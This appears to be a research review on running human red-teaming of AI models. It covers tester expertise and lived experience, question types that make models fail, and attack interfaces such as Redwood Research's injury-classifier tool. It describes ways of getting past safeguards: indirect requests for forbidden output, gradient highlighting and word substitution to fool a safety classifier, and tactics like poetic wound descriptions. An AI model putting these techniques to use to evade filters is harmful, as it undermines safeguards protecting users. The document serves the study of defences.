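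Selection and effort could both explain the experts' scores. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, and the two scores, a person's best result and the sum of all their results, both tend to rise with the number of attempts. People who rate themselves as experts at jailbreaking presumably enjoy it more and may have kept going longer. Participants also made at least 766 failed attempts, more than eight each on average, so "often succeeded" means that many participants succeeded, not that a high share of attempts did.

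Another problem is that self-rated expertise may not reflect skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tests how well people and models can tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared themselves experts in the English language got 68.5% right, and those who had not got 69.0%, probably because the recruitment site never made clear what it meant by expertise. Students recruited locally got 80.8%. Yu and colleagues asked about a much more specific skill, familiarity with jailbreaking, and their two groups behaved differently, so their scale probably measured something. But that familiarity combines practice at the task with knowledge of the model, and the study cannot separate the two.

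*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology paper for FAR.AI's leaderboard, tests automated attacks, comparing those a program assembled at random from a pool of components with those built under expert guidance. Guidance raised the success rate against every susceptible model, and generally helped most where random search already did well. Across ten combinations of model and type of harm, the two methods' success rates were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.93). The paper concludes that experts amplified weaknesses random search had already found and did not find new ones.

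That conclusion may be too strong. The correlation shows that both methods found the same combinations easy, but an expert could still have discovered a new weakness in one of them. The ten combinations also involve only two models, Grok and Gemini.

### Knowledge of the subject

Romero Diaz and colleagues thought that they wrote better questions about topics they knew. Their results by topic were as follows.

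| Topic of the passage | Questions that fooled the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Literature | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Music | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Technology | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| TV and movies | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| History | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| Video games | 5 of 14 | 36% |
| Sports | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| Comics | 1 of 3 | 33% |

The team says it knew more about music, science and technology than about comics, sports and video games. The combined counts are 11 of 17 for the familiar topics and 14 of 40 for the unfamiliar ones. But the counts are tiny. One different result in technology would move its share by 25 percentage points. A writer with an even chance on every question would get four out of four one time in sixteen, so a run like that is not very surprising among nine topics.

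The passages on literature and music tended to tell a story, while those on sports, history and television were full of lists and data. The team found stories easier to work with, so its members may have done well on music either because they knew about music or because of how the music passages were written.

They suggest hiring specialists for technical subjects and crowdworkers for general knowledge. Several medical projects have hired specialists, but in ways that make it hard to tell what the specialists' knowledge contributed. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals, who worked in teams to write 376 prompts based on realistic clinical work. Across four versions of ChatGPT, 20.1% of the 1,504 responses were inappropriate.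 That figure combines everyone's prompts, so we can't tell from it whether clinicians elicited more failures than engineers did.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle conversations about teenagers' mental health, used twelve clinicians. Over 100 people applied through an open advertisement. The team interviewed 19 and chose seven after a paid trial in which candidates drafted scenarios and reviewed one another's. The other five came from earlier collaborations. The trial seems a good way to find people who can write scenarios, but it also means the seven are better at writing them than most clinicians. If they did better than untested laypeople, selection through the trial might explain as much of the difference as their clinical training.

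The best-known claim that expertise doesn't matter comes from the Bias-a-thon, a 2023 competition at Penn State University that challenged students and staff to get biased outputs from AI tools. The university's press release, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, reports that everyday users' intuitive strategies were "just as effective" as experts' technical ones.

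For *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues analysed 75 prompts from 52 participants and interviewed nine of them about their methods. They then compared the kinds of strategy participants described with the kinds experts use in published research. Some, such as role-play, appeared in both. Only the participants described asking about under-represented groups, and only the published research included attacks that optimise strings of characters. The paper does not compare how often participants and experts succeeded. No expert attacked the same models for the same goals, and participants submitted only prompts that had worked, so their success rate is unknown.

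Guo, Venkit and colleagues retested the prompts and report that 53 of the 66 they could test worked again, but the test was easy to pass. A prompt that asked for a story passed if any of nine models wrote one biased story. A prompt that asked for a choice between two options passed if one model favoured the same option more than 70% of the time, even if that option was the unprejudiced one.

Guo, Venkit and colleagues acknowledge that many of their "everyday users" had relevant expertise. The nine interviewees included students of computer science and cybersecurity and two people from informatics. Another, who had a master's degree in religious studies, recommended asking a model about things "you know a lot about" because the bias is then easier to spot. The study is decent evidence that people can find biased outputs without knowing technical attacks, but it isn't evidence that they do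 so as often as experts or that they can do it without knowing the subject.

### Recognising a failure and causing one

The religious-studies graduate described how to notice bias, which is a different skill from provoking it. When testers rate their own attempts, their recorded success rates depend on both how many of the model's failures they provoke and how many of those they notice.

In a hypothetical example, a layperson and a doctor type the same medical questions, and the model gets 20% of them wrong. If the layperson notices half of the errors, the doctor notices 90%, and neither raises a false alarm, the layperson will record a success rate of 10% and the doctor 18%. The doctor appears almost twice as good at making the model fail, but the difference arises only because the doctor notices more of the errors.

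Laypeople would miss many of the errors that Chang and colleagues found. In one case, the model supported its advice with three real papers and named the right journals, but none of the papers backed up the advice. In another, a patient's notes used an abbreviation for compression devices that prevent blood clots, and the model said the patient was getting no such treatment. Reviewers needed medical knowledge and considerable time to catch errors like these.

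The model's failures often had less to do with medicine than with how testers asked. It frequently gave inappropriate responses when testers approached a questionable topic indirectly and wrote as if the model would answer. An engineer could learn to do this as easily as a doctor could.

Subject knowledge can still help testers cause failures by giving them ideas about where to look. Doctors know that some kidney-function formulas used to include a correction for race, and someone who has never heard of these formulas wouldn't think to ask about them. But specialists can also misjudge what is difficult for a model. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares models with five French speakers on trivia at three levels of difficulty. The people did steadily worse from beginner to expert questions. On the topics that models knew least about, the models did little better than guessing at every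 level, so a beginner's question would have exposed the gap as well as an expert's.

Obscure questions also make errors harder to diagnose. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* points out that when a model gets one wrong, a non-specialist can't easily tell whether it reasoned badly, misunderstood the question or lacked the fact. The people who have to fix the model are usually non-specialists.

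If eliciting failures and judging them are separate skills, different people can supply them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used simulated users to hold 810 conversations with chatbots about mental health, then had 27 doctors rate a sample of 375 exchanges for safety. The researchers checked every doctor's licence number, but none of the doctors reported specialising in mental health. Seventeen gave no specialty, and the other ten were general practitioners, non-specialists and an anaesthetist. A project with human testers could likewise let anyone good at eliciting failures do that work and pay specialists only to judge the results. The specialists would also need to read the attempts that testers had dismissed, because a tester who can't recognise a failure will discard some real ones.

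### Lived experience of the harm

Kim and colleagues studied people who had experienced a harm themselves. In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory term for universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates face prejudice in hiring, friendship and marriage. The researchers advertised on two Korean online forums, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants had to describe distressing experiences of the stereotype. The researchers turned away seven who showed signs of trauma and selected 20.

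The participants first had 20 minutes of instruction on AI bias, red-teaming and the worksheet. Each then chose a target model, often ChatGPT, and had 45 minutes to make it produce harmful content about graduates like themselves, with six optional prompt templates to help. By their own judgment, they succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, an average of 2.6 successes each, with prompts that averaged only 17 words.

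Many participants based their prompts on their own memories. One private tutor had heard that parents in certain districts only wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor turned this into a scene in which a parent interviews a *jibangdae* graduate for a tutoring job and then belittles the graduate to a friend. Others remembered how a particular slight had felt and steered the conversation towards the same feeling. When a reply made them uneasy, they took it as a sign of progress and asked a follow-up question. Several believed that outsiders couldn't have done this.

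They may be right, but the study included no outsiders for comparison. Graduates of Seoul universities, given the same templates and 45 minutes, might have done just as well. The participants also had other advantages, since they had chosen to take part, had received training, and could pick a model they already used. One participant failed at every attempt, so lived experience did not guarantee success.

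Judging and eliciting are hard to separate here too. Participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49). They may have been better at provoking the model. But because they rated their own results, they may instead have counted more replies as harmful. Participants often called a reply harmful if it described discrimination accurately without criticising it, which someone outside the group might well have passed as safe. If the people affected are the best judges of the harm, their stricter standard is a good reason to involve them, though it still says little about whether they are better at causing failures. (Matching testers to the group under discussion also affects which scenarios they think of.)

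The work was tiring. On ten-point scales, participants rated their effort at 8.4, mental demand at 7.0, their own performance at 6.5, frustration at 5.8, time pressure at 5.5 and physical demand at 4.1. They filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The table below gives Cohen's d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By convention, a value of 0.8 or more is considered large.

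| Measure | Change after the task | Size of change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotion | rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's own group | fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | no significant change | – |
| Positive emotion | no significant change | – |

The rises in distress and negative emotion are large enough to take seriously even with 20 people. The fall in esteem for the group only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and with this many measures one such result could easily be chance. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants. Some participants took the model's replies to be what other people in society secretly thought.

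Participants could feel worse after a successful attack than after a failed one. One felt proud of a successful attack but saddened by what it had produced, and another felt relieved when the model refused and defended people like her. But the participant who never succeeded felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to make the model call *jibangdae* students inferior. Most participants said they were willing to take part again, and 14 of the 20 thought 45 minutes was too short.

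The study has no comparison group for distress, just as it has none for the success rate. Reading 45 minutes of abuse aimed at someone else might also be upsetting, and the study can't show how much worse it is when the reader is the target. An organiser deciding whether to recruit from an affected group has good evidence that the work distresses these testers, but much weaker evidence on how many extra failures they would find.

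### An experiment that would isolate practice

None of these studies separates practice at the task from other kinds of familiarity. An experiment could do so fairly simply, because researchers can assign both practice and knowledge of the model at random.

An experiment could test separately whether practice with the interface and familiarity with the target model help people who have never red-teamed. One coin toss would decide whether each person spends two hours practising on the testing interface against a different model, and a second would decide whether they spend two hours in ordinary conversation with the target. Unrelated computer work would replace any activity a person isn't assigned, so that everyone arrives equally tired. They would then all attack the same frozen version of the target, for the same time and pay, on topics they can't skip. Judges who don't know which group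 an attempt came from would read every attempt, including those the tester considered failures.

A fair comparison of practised testers and novices would also need to give everyone the same instructions. In simulations with 20,812 observations across five target models, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that success rates varied with the instructions' length, their detail, and whether they contained examples or definitions of harm. If practised testers got a fuller briefing than novices, the briefing could explain any difference in their success rates.

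Researchers can't assign people to careers, but they can have nurses and accountants each test the model on both nursing and accounting. If the nurses did better on both subjects, they might simply be better testers. If each group did better than the other on its own subject, general talent could not explain the result. The same approach would work for lived experience, with two groups who each face a different stereotype.

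Such a study would have to be bigger than most of those above. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in validated failures from 10% to 15% of attempts, it would need about 680 attempts in each of two groups. It would need more if each person made several attempts, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. If each person makes 20 attempts and differences between people account for a tenth of the variation in success, each group needs about 2,000 attempts, or 100 people. Because each coin toss splits the whole sample in half, 200 people would be enough to measure the average effects of both practice and knowledge of the model. That is more than twice as many as Yu and colleagues recruited, but fewer than the 324 who took part in Anthropic's exercise in 2022.

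An organiser with a large group of testers could also test whether familiarity helps, with almost no extra work, by giving a random half of them a trial run and starting the other half straight away.

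## Which kinds of question make a model fail?

An organiser can also tell testers which kinds of question to try. Good advice is hard to find, partly because the questions that fool models keep changing, and partly because most published figures mix up what models get wrong with what people find easy to write. Nearly all the evidence is about errors, since a question's type is easiest to define when the question has a right answer.

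### The main types

Researchers usually classify questions by what someone has to do to answer them. Wallace and colleagues read the editing records of 100 of their trivia questions and identified six types. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of questions that are easy for people, divides five broad areas into 23 narrower abilities.

The table has one harmless example of each main type. The missing-answer example is invented, and the others come from published studies.

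| Type | Example | The error |
|---|---|---|
| Several reasoning steps (Wallace and colleagues) | Name the man honoured by the building where the "I Have a Dream" speech took place. | The answer is Abraham Lincoln, by way of the Lincoln Memorial. The program stopped at the speech and answered Martin Luther King Jr. |
| Calculation (Wallace and colleagues) | Name the number that is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae. | The answer is 450. The program recognised the battle, did no sum and answered "Battle of Thermopylae". |
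| Distractor (Wallace and colleagues) | Name the president who was edited into the film *Contact* and played the saxophone on a talk show. | The answer is Bill Clinton. The film clue suggests an actor, and the program answered Don Cheadle, although its training data contained the saxophone clue. |
| List, or answer in several parts (Romero Diaz and colleagues) | At what times is the eastern walkway open to pedestrians only? | It closes at 6 pm, or at 9 pm during daylight saving time. The model gave a single closing time, 3:30 pm, in a passage with two very similar phrases. |
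| Negation (Kelly and colleagues) | How many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them? | The answer is four. A model has to find every mug and then leave out the steaming ones. |
| Missing answer (invented) | A passage says when a bridge opened but not what it cost. What did it cost? | There is no answer. A model that has to choose words from the passage will return something anyway, perhaps the year. |
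| Perception (Kelly and colleagues) | Give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. | The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. One misread letter or colour spoils the whole answer. |

Many questions belong to more than one type. The mug question involves negation, counting and perception, so a developer can't tell from a wrong answer which of these the model got wrong. Kelly and colleagues tried to avoid this by requiring each of their starting questions to test a single ability, but that is hard to do. For example, they classify the neon sign question as colour identification, although answering it also requires reading and counting letters.

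### Is the type hard for the model or easy for the tester?

The number of failures that testers find with one type of question depends on the tester as well as the model:

**validated failures per hour = valid questions written per hour × share of them that the model gets wrong**

A count of failures by question type doesn't show how often the model fails on each type, which a developer deciding what to fix would want to know. Suppose a tester can write ten valid questions (ones that people can answer) an hour by rewording familiar facts, and the model gets 10% of them wrong. The same tester can write only two valid multi-step questions an hour, but the model gets 40% of those wrong. Rewording produces 1 failure an hour and multi-step questions produce 0.8, so the tester would be right to prefer rewording, even though the model is four times as likely to fail on a multi-step question.

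The best-known breakdown by type is a count of this kind. In the sample that Wallace and colleagues classified, 38% of the questions reworded a clue that the program had seen in training. Another 26% used a clue that was new to it, 25% needed several reasoning steps and 15% combined clues that the program had seen separately. Only 7% had distractors that pointed to the wrong type of answer, and 5% needed logic or arithmetic. (The shares add up to 116% because a question could count under more than one type.)

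These figures are shares of the questions that people wrote, so rewording's place at the top doesn't show that it is the programs' greatest weakness. Arithmetic may be rare simply because trivia writers don't usually ask for calculations. Writers who could not fool the program could still submit their questions, so some questions in each group may not have fooled any program.

### Trivia writers against two kinds of program

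The whole collection has 1,213 questions by 115 writers, who could see the program's guesses and the evidence behind them as they wrote. They aimed 807 questions at a search program, which looks for earlier text that shares words with the question, and the other 406 at a neural network trained to predict the answer directly from the question's words.

Questions written against the search program also made the neural networks fail more often. One network that nobody had targeted got 54.1% of ordinary questions right, but only 32.4% of the ones written against the search program. Questions written against the neural network, however, had little effect on the search program.

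One of the questions about Tiananmen Square helps explain the difference. The network could answer it from a clue about the newspaper *World Economic Herald*. The writer then added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of communist leaders that starts with the bearded Marx and ends with the clean-shaven Mao. After that, the network no longer responded to the newspaper clue. A search program mostly ignores words it can't match, so unfamiliar clues have little effect on it. Whether a type of question works can therefore depend on how the target is built, and a tester who changes targets may have to start again.

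Wallace and colleagues found that obscure answers accounted for little, if any, of the new questions' difficulty for programs. The average answer appeared in 14.9 training questions, against 16.9 for ordinary test questions. A bigger difference was that names in the new questions matched names in the training questions less often (an overlap of 0.38 against 0.46). This is consistent with writers removing give-away names, as the writer of the Brahms question did with Pohl.

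The researchers also tried the questions in live matches between people and computers. The strongest quiz program of the time, built by the company Studio Ousia, had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions. It then lost 300–30 to a human team of similar standard on forty questions written against the search program. At a second, larger event, seven human teams, ranging from high school players to national champions, played programs on more than 400 questions written against the neural network. The human teams won every match.

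The first match is more informative because the writers had never seen the Studio Ousia program, so their questions must have exposed a weakness that several programs shared. The reversal seems too large to explain just by this being a single match, or by the human team being different from the one that had lost before.

### Two teams against the same model

The 2022 competition that Romero Diaz and colleagues entered allows a rare comparison between teams, because they all attacked the same unchanging model. The winning team, "longhorns", argues in *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) that testers should plan their questions systematically, with the help of linguistics.

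The model got 62% of the longhorns' questions wrong, counted before anyone had validated the questions. The competition's platform counted 47 successes out of 100 for Romero Diaz and colleagues. They thought that two of those came from their own mistakes and that the platform's lenient word-matching had missed ten others, so by their own count they fooled the model 55 times.

The gap between 62 and 47 is slightly larger than chance would usually produce with 100 questions per team. But the longhorns came first, and contest winners have often had luck as well as skill. Teams could also skip passages, so the two sets of questions probably concerned different kinds of text. The result fits with the idea that systematic planning helps, but doesn't show how much.

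The longhorns compare their types of question without giving success rates, but they explain why some distractors failed, which is more useful. A distractor has to be the same sort of thing as the answer. If the question asks for a person, other people in the passage can mislead the model, but dates and places probably won't. Many passages contain only one or two things of the right sort, so the tester has few distractors to choose from.

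A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Imagine a model that can tell what sort of answer a question wants but otherwise guesses among the candidates in the passage. With k candidates it is wrong with probability

**1 − 1/k**

That gives an error rate of 75% for a passage that names four people, 50% for two and zero for one, even though the model reads equally poorly in all three cases. A tester who happened to get passages with one name each would conclude that distractors don't work.

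Including several plausible answers in a passage did not always make the model fail, though. Romero Diaz and colleagues asked which political associate of Abraham Lincoln knew of his illness on the way to Gettysburg. The model tended to answer questions like this correctly even when the paragraph contained several other names, and it was generally good with names, dates and short phrases. The team had more success fooling the model with questions that asked both what happened and why, or whose answers depended on separate parts of the passage. Yet the team's list of favourite strategies also includes asking about things that appear several times in a paragraph, which seems very similar to using distractors. Perhaps distractors worked for some kinds of thing but not for names.

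The format of the competition also affected the results. Answers had to be a continuous stretch of the passage, and the model tended to give short ones. When asked for the full location of a television show's plot, it answered "South Pacific Ocean", but the team wanted a mysterious island somewhere in that ocean. A chat model that writes its answers freely might not have this weakness.

An organiser could measure how weak a model is on each type of question by assigning the types to testers at random and recording every attempt, including abandoned ones. Neither team did this, because both were trying to win.

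### From text to pictures

Easy questions rarely fool the best current models on the first try. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions in November 2026, and the top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Scores were lower when models had to be consistent. The questions formed 136 families of four closely related versions, and a model passed a family only if it got all four right on repeated tries. The top five passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

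These models seldom lacked the ability to answer. Given several tries, the top five found the right answer in every family. Among a dozen representative models, even the least consistent passed at least 98.5% of families on the lenient measure, compared with 18.6% on the strict one.

The best models' mistakes must also have clustered in a minority of families. If each of sixteen answers (four tries at four versions) had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only about 61% of families (0.97^16), and the best models did much better than that. A wrong answer to one version therefore suggests that a tester will find more in the same family. A single right answer is a poor reason to move on, since repeating the question takes almost no effort and writing three variants takes a few minutes.

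Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity’s First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

The 73% makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is, because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) came with an image. Allowing for that, if the models attempted every question equally often, a question with an image was at least about twice as likely as a text question to get a wrong answer. That is a big difference, but text questions are still worth trying.

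Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that were simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and surprising when a leading model got them wrong. Each question also had to have caused at least one error when five models tried it four times each. The results therefore describe failures that people find striking, and there may be many dull ones that this method excludes.

"Perception" is also a broad label. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into seven categories and 21 subcategories, from reading text in images to following things visually. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six models solved 9 of 85 visual puzzles (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Some of the puzzles involve counting regions or connected shapes, which requires looking carefully over the whole picture. The models did not all solve the same puzzles, so a tester can't assume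 that an image that fools one will fool another. Suggesting that testers try counting scattered objects is more useful, at least for now, than telling them to "try images", which is vague.

### How quickly a list of types goes out of date

Trick questions in text used to be a dependable way to embarrass a model. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions of this sort, along with others about space, time and social situations. Its website used to announce that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" the best models. Its creators have now crossed those two words out, together with a sentence that put the leading model at 81.9% and people at 83.7%. (The human figure came from nine participants, so a lead of 1.8 points never meant much.)

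Hard questions haven't stayed difficult for models much longer. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions, includes only those that models of the time got wrong. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), models scored between 2.7% and 8% on it in early 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the top score had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026. Choosing questions that current models fail makes launch scores low almost by definition, so scores would have risen somewhat with any new set of models. Even so, a tester who worked from a list of 2025's failures throughout 2026 would have wasted a lot of time.

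The method for finding productive types of question has stayed useful much longer than the types themselves, and it doesn't require testers to know a model's current weakness beforehand. Kelly and colleagues collected errors that people had posted on social media after new models came out, and sorted them into the five broad areas. They then gathered 500 trial questions from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams, and based their narrower categories on the abilities each question needed. Finally, they wrote new questions for each category and kept those that still caused an error. Wallace's trivia writers did something similar on a smaller scale in 2018. They watched for a program's mistakes, guessed at the cause and wrote another question to exploit it.

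The method yields less than it used to, at least on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues selected their questions in May and June 2026, and by November the best models were getting nearly all of them right on a single try. We can't tell from this how fast the weaknesses disappeared, because one error in twenty answers was enough for a question to qualify, and some may have been nearly solved from the start. Google evidently expects to need replacements. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest alongside the test, and Rojas reports that it offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that models still get wrong. The contest runs until 15 December.

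### Open and subtle requests for forbidden output

Testers who want a model to break its rules can ask openly for what the rules forbid or make the request less obvious.

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that subtle requests work better than open ones. Openly asking for a fake news story never worked in Yu and colleagues' study, while indirect questions often worked for Chang and colleagues' medical testers. Neither study gives success rates for both kinds of request within the same category of harm, and both used older models.

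The subject of a request probably matters a great deal, since AISI found that the same model can be much easier to break on some subjects than on others. An open request on a lightly defended subject might well succeed more often than a subtle one on a heavily defended subject. Averaging across subjects would then make open requests seem more effective than they are.

Apparent failures from subtle requests are also less likely to be confirmed at validation. If a model complies with an open request for something forbidden, few people will dispute that it broke the rules. The more innocent a request looks, the more likely the answer really is acceptable. Suppose open requests get the desired output 1% of the time and judges confirm every case as a violation, while subtle requests get it 20% of the time and judges confirm one case in twenty. Both approaches then produce one validated failure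 per hundred attempts, although the tester will think subtlety works twenty times as well.

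## Which interface features help a tester improve an attempt?

Whatever kind of question a tester chooses, the first version often doesn't work and the tester has to change it. Wallace's trivia writers did this by watching a program's guesses as they typed. Later researchers built interfaces that give more help. Their main features are:

- a live score that shows how close the current version is to fooling the target
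- highlighting of the words that most influence the target's output
- a ranked list of substitutes for any word
- an existing example to edit
- suggestions from a second model, which the tester can accept, change or ignore

Suggestions have the best evidence of helping, as long as the program suggests inputs that the target model already gets wrong. Researchers have mostly tested the other features together, so it is hard to say how much each one helps.

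### How the features work

A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) normally calculates a probability for each category and returns the most likely one. An interface that shows only the category hides most of a tester's progress. Suppose a tester wants a hostile message to pass as friendly, and the classifier gives one draft a 99% chance of being hostile and another 55%. Both drafts are labeled "hostile", but a live score would show the tester that the second is close to passing.

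Highlighting shows testers where a change is likely to matter, and there are several ways to decide which words to highlight. The fastest uses gradients. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. If f(x) is the target's score for the text x, and eᵢ is the embedding of token i, then

**saliency of token i = ‖∂f(x) ÷ ∂eᵢ‖**

The expression between the bars is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly. The bars stand for the length of the list (the square root of the sum of the squares), which gives each token a single figure. The interface ranks the tokens by this figure and highlights the highest. One backward calculation through the network gives the slopes for all the tokens, so the highlighting can update as the tester types.

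Highlighting words by gradient length doesn't show testers whether a word gives the attempt away or helps disguise it. Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes, so the score may not move as the gradient suggests when a tester makes a large change, such as replacing "sword" with "spoon".

A slower method is to delete each word in turn and see what happens. You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, describe two attack algorithms that use it. If y is the label that the target gives the full text, then

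**importance of word i = P(y | full text) − P(y | text without word i)**

If a target assigns a 90% probability to a film review being negative, and 60% without the word "waste", the importance of "waste" is 0.30. When deleting a word changes the predicted label, the algorithms add the rise in the new label's probability. With only two labels, that rise equals the fall in the old label's probability, so the word's score is twice that fall. Another algorithm that You and Lowd describe also factors in how much the best available replacement would change the prediction, so a word whose deletion has a large effect can still rank low if it has no useful synonym.

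LIME, a general method for explaining predictions, hides many random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. It gives each word a weight that shows whether the word counts for or against a label.

A ranked list of substitutes shows the tester how actual word changes affect the target's score. When the tester clicks on a word, a language model proposes others that would fit the gap. The program tries each one in the text, gets the target's new score, and puts the most helpful at the top. The tester picks one and moves on to another word. For five words with twenty substitutes each, going one word at a time takes only 100 scores, while trying every combination would take 3.2 million. However, it can miss pairs of changes that work only together.

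Existing examples and generated suggestions give the tester something to start from. *A Visual Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation* (2019) argues that people find it hard to invent adversarial texts but easy to pick the best of several. In the tool it describes, an algorithm makes the first changes and a person then revises them. The tool locks every word the person has edited, because the algorithm might otherwise change it back.

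### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a tool with most of these features and timed people with and without it. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues wanted a story-writing model that would never introduce an injury. The model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier then scored how likely it was to introduce or worsen an injury, and the system discarded sentences that scored above a threshold. Injuries included anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness and death.

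The testers, who were contractors, had to write a passage whose last sentence involved an injury but which the classifier rated safe. They could submit a passage once its score fell below 0.05. At first they had only a text box and the live score. Ziegler told Filan (2022), in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability*, that the score gave them some sense of whether they were getting closer. They wrote 1,492 training examples with these two features.

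After Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier on these attacks, new ones became harder to write. The team then gave the contractors an existing injurious passage to edit, along with a tool that highlighted text in yellow based on gradients. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool showed a ranked list of substitutes. It could also suggest tokens to insert.

In one published attack log, much of the tester's work was repairing the sense of the passage after the tool's changes. The starting passage, about searching rubble for bodies, scored 0.67 at 3:27 p.m. The tester accepted suggestions that included changing binoculars to a rifle, then edited the sentence by hand so that looking through a rifle made sense. By 3:35 the score was 0.27, and by 3:42 more suggestions had lowered it to 0.066. The tester then added a clause without the tool's help, and the score rose to 0.11.

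Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors as they attacked two classifiers. The baseline was trained without any attacks. The final classifier was trained on attacks the contractors wrote unaided, machine-written paraphrases of those attacks, and attacks made with the tool.

| Target | Time per success without the tool | Time per success with the tool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline classifier | 20 min (16 to 24) | 13 min (12 to 14) | 1.5 |
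| Final classifier | 44 min (31 to 67) | 26 min (24 to 29) | 1.7 |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

The tool cut the time testers needed by a bit more than a third against the baseline and by about two fifths against the final classifier. The saving looks slightly larger against the final classifier, which was harder to fool, but the intervals are much too wide to be sure. Retraining added more time than the tool saved, since testers with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, longer than testers without it had needed for the baseline.

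### Why an early test suggested a tenfold gain

In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues reported that the tool made people ten times as productive. They based this on an informal test with one contractor, who attacked a classifier trained on the unaided attacks and the paraphrases. The contractor succeeded once every 20 minutes with the tool, then only once in 3.5 hours after the team took it away.

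The tenfold figure therefore depends on a single success. If the contractor's true rate without the tool were one success every 40 minutes, the tool's advantage would be twofold. We would then expect about five successes in 3.5 hours, and the chance of getting no more than one would be about 3%. Bad luck could explain the result, but frustration probably contributed. The contractor had got used to the tool and found the task much more frustrating after losing it. Someone who had never used it might have succeeded more often. The later comparison, which produced the smaller gains in the table, deserves much more weight because it involved more people.

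In the same informal test, the contractor submitted a passage every 7 minutes with the tool, but reviewers agreed that the passage contained an injury only about a third of the time. Counting submissions without validating them would have made the tool look nearly three times as fast as it was.

### Borderline successes and repeated tactics

Many of the validated successes were weak. Pairs of reviewers disagreed about 10.2% of the attacks in the final evaluation, compared with 0.39% of ordinary passages. Reviewers could not answer "unsure" because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied them, and Ziegler and colleagues say many borderline passages ended up as "yes". One researcher also rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. Of these, the worst against the baseline mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst against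 the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died some time earlier. Contractors would presumably have needed more than 26 minutes to find a clear-cut failure of the final classifier.

Ziegler discussed these problems again in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), a retrospective posted under the username dmz. He does not blame the contractors. They were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so they naturally wrote about borderline injuries. The live score probably encouraged this, since it measured how well a passage fooled the classifier, not how serious the injury was.

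Many contractors also found a simple tactic and kept reusing it. Surge AI, one of the firms that supplied them, gives two examples. A writer could say that something had to happen to prevent an injury and then say that it hadn't happened, or could describe a wound in poetic language. More basic tricks, such as euphemisms and double negatives, had already failed. The Redwood team updated the target only once while collecting attacks made with the tool, so a tactic that worked could keep working for a long time. Ziegler thinks that frequent small updates would have forced people to find new tactics.

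He also suspects that the final classifier had partly learned to recognise signs of the tool's output. Attacks written without the tool also became slower to write, which is some evidence against this. But the training data included unaided attacks too, so neither timing shows how well the classifier would handle a new kind of attack.

After publication, one of Ziegler's colleagues used the tool to find a much more blatant failure in about 40 minutes. A character in the passage unmistakably dies, but the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The colleague surrounded the death with incongruous words, then went over them several times and replaced many with the tool's top suggestion. The retrospective suggests that the tool's advantage may be much bigger for failures like this one, since finding the right words by hand would be painstaking. That seems plausible, but nobody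 timed a similar search without the tool, and the colleague knew the system far better than a contractor would.

The Redwood team did not test the features separately. The substitution list may have provided most of the benefit and the highlighting little, or the highlighting may have saved testers from clicking on words that didn't matter.

### Suggestions that already fool the target

Bartolo and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to separating the effects of individual features. Their crowdworkers wrote reading-comprehension questions, and some of them had a "generative annotation assistant". The worker highlighted an answer in the passage, pressed a button, and got a question that a second model had written for that answer. The worker could use the question, edit it, ask for another or ignore it.

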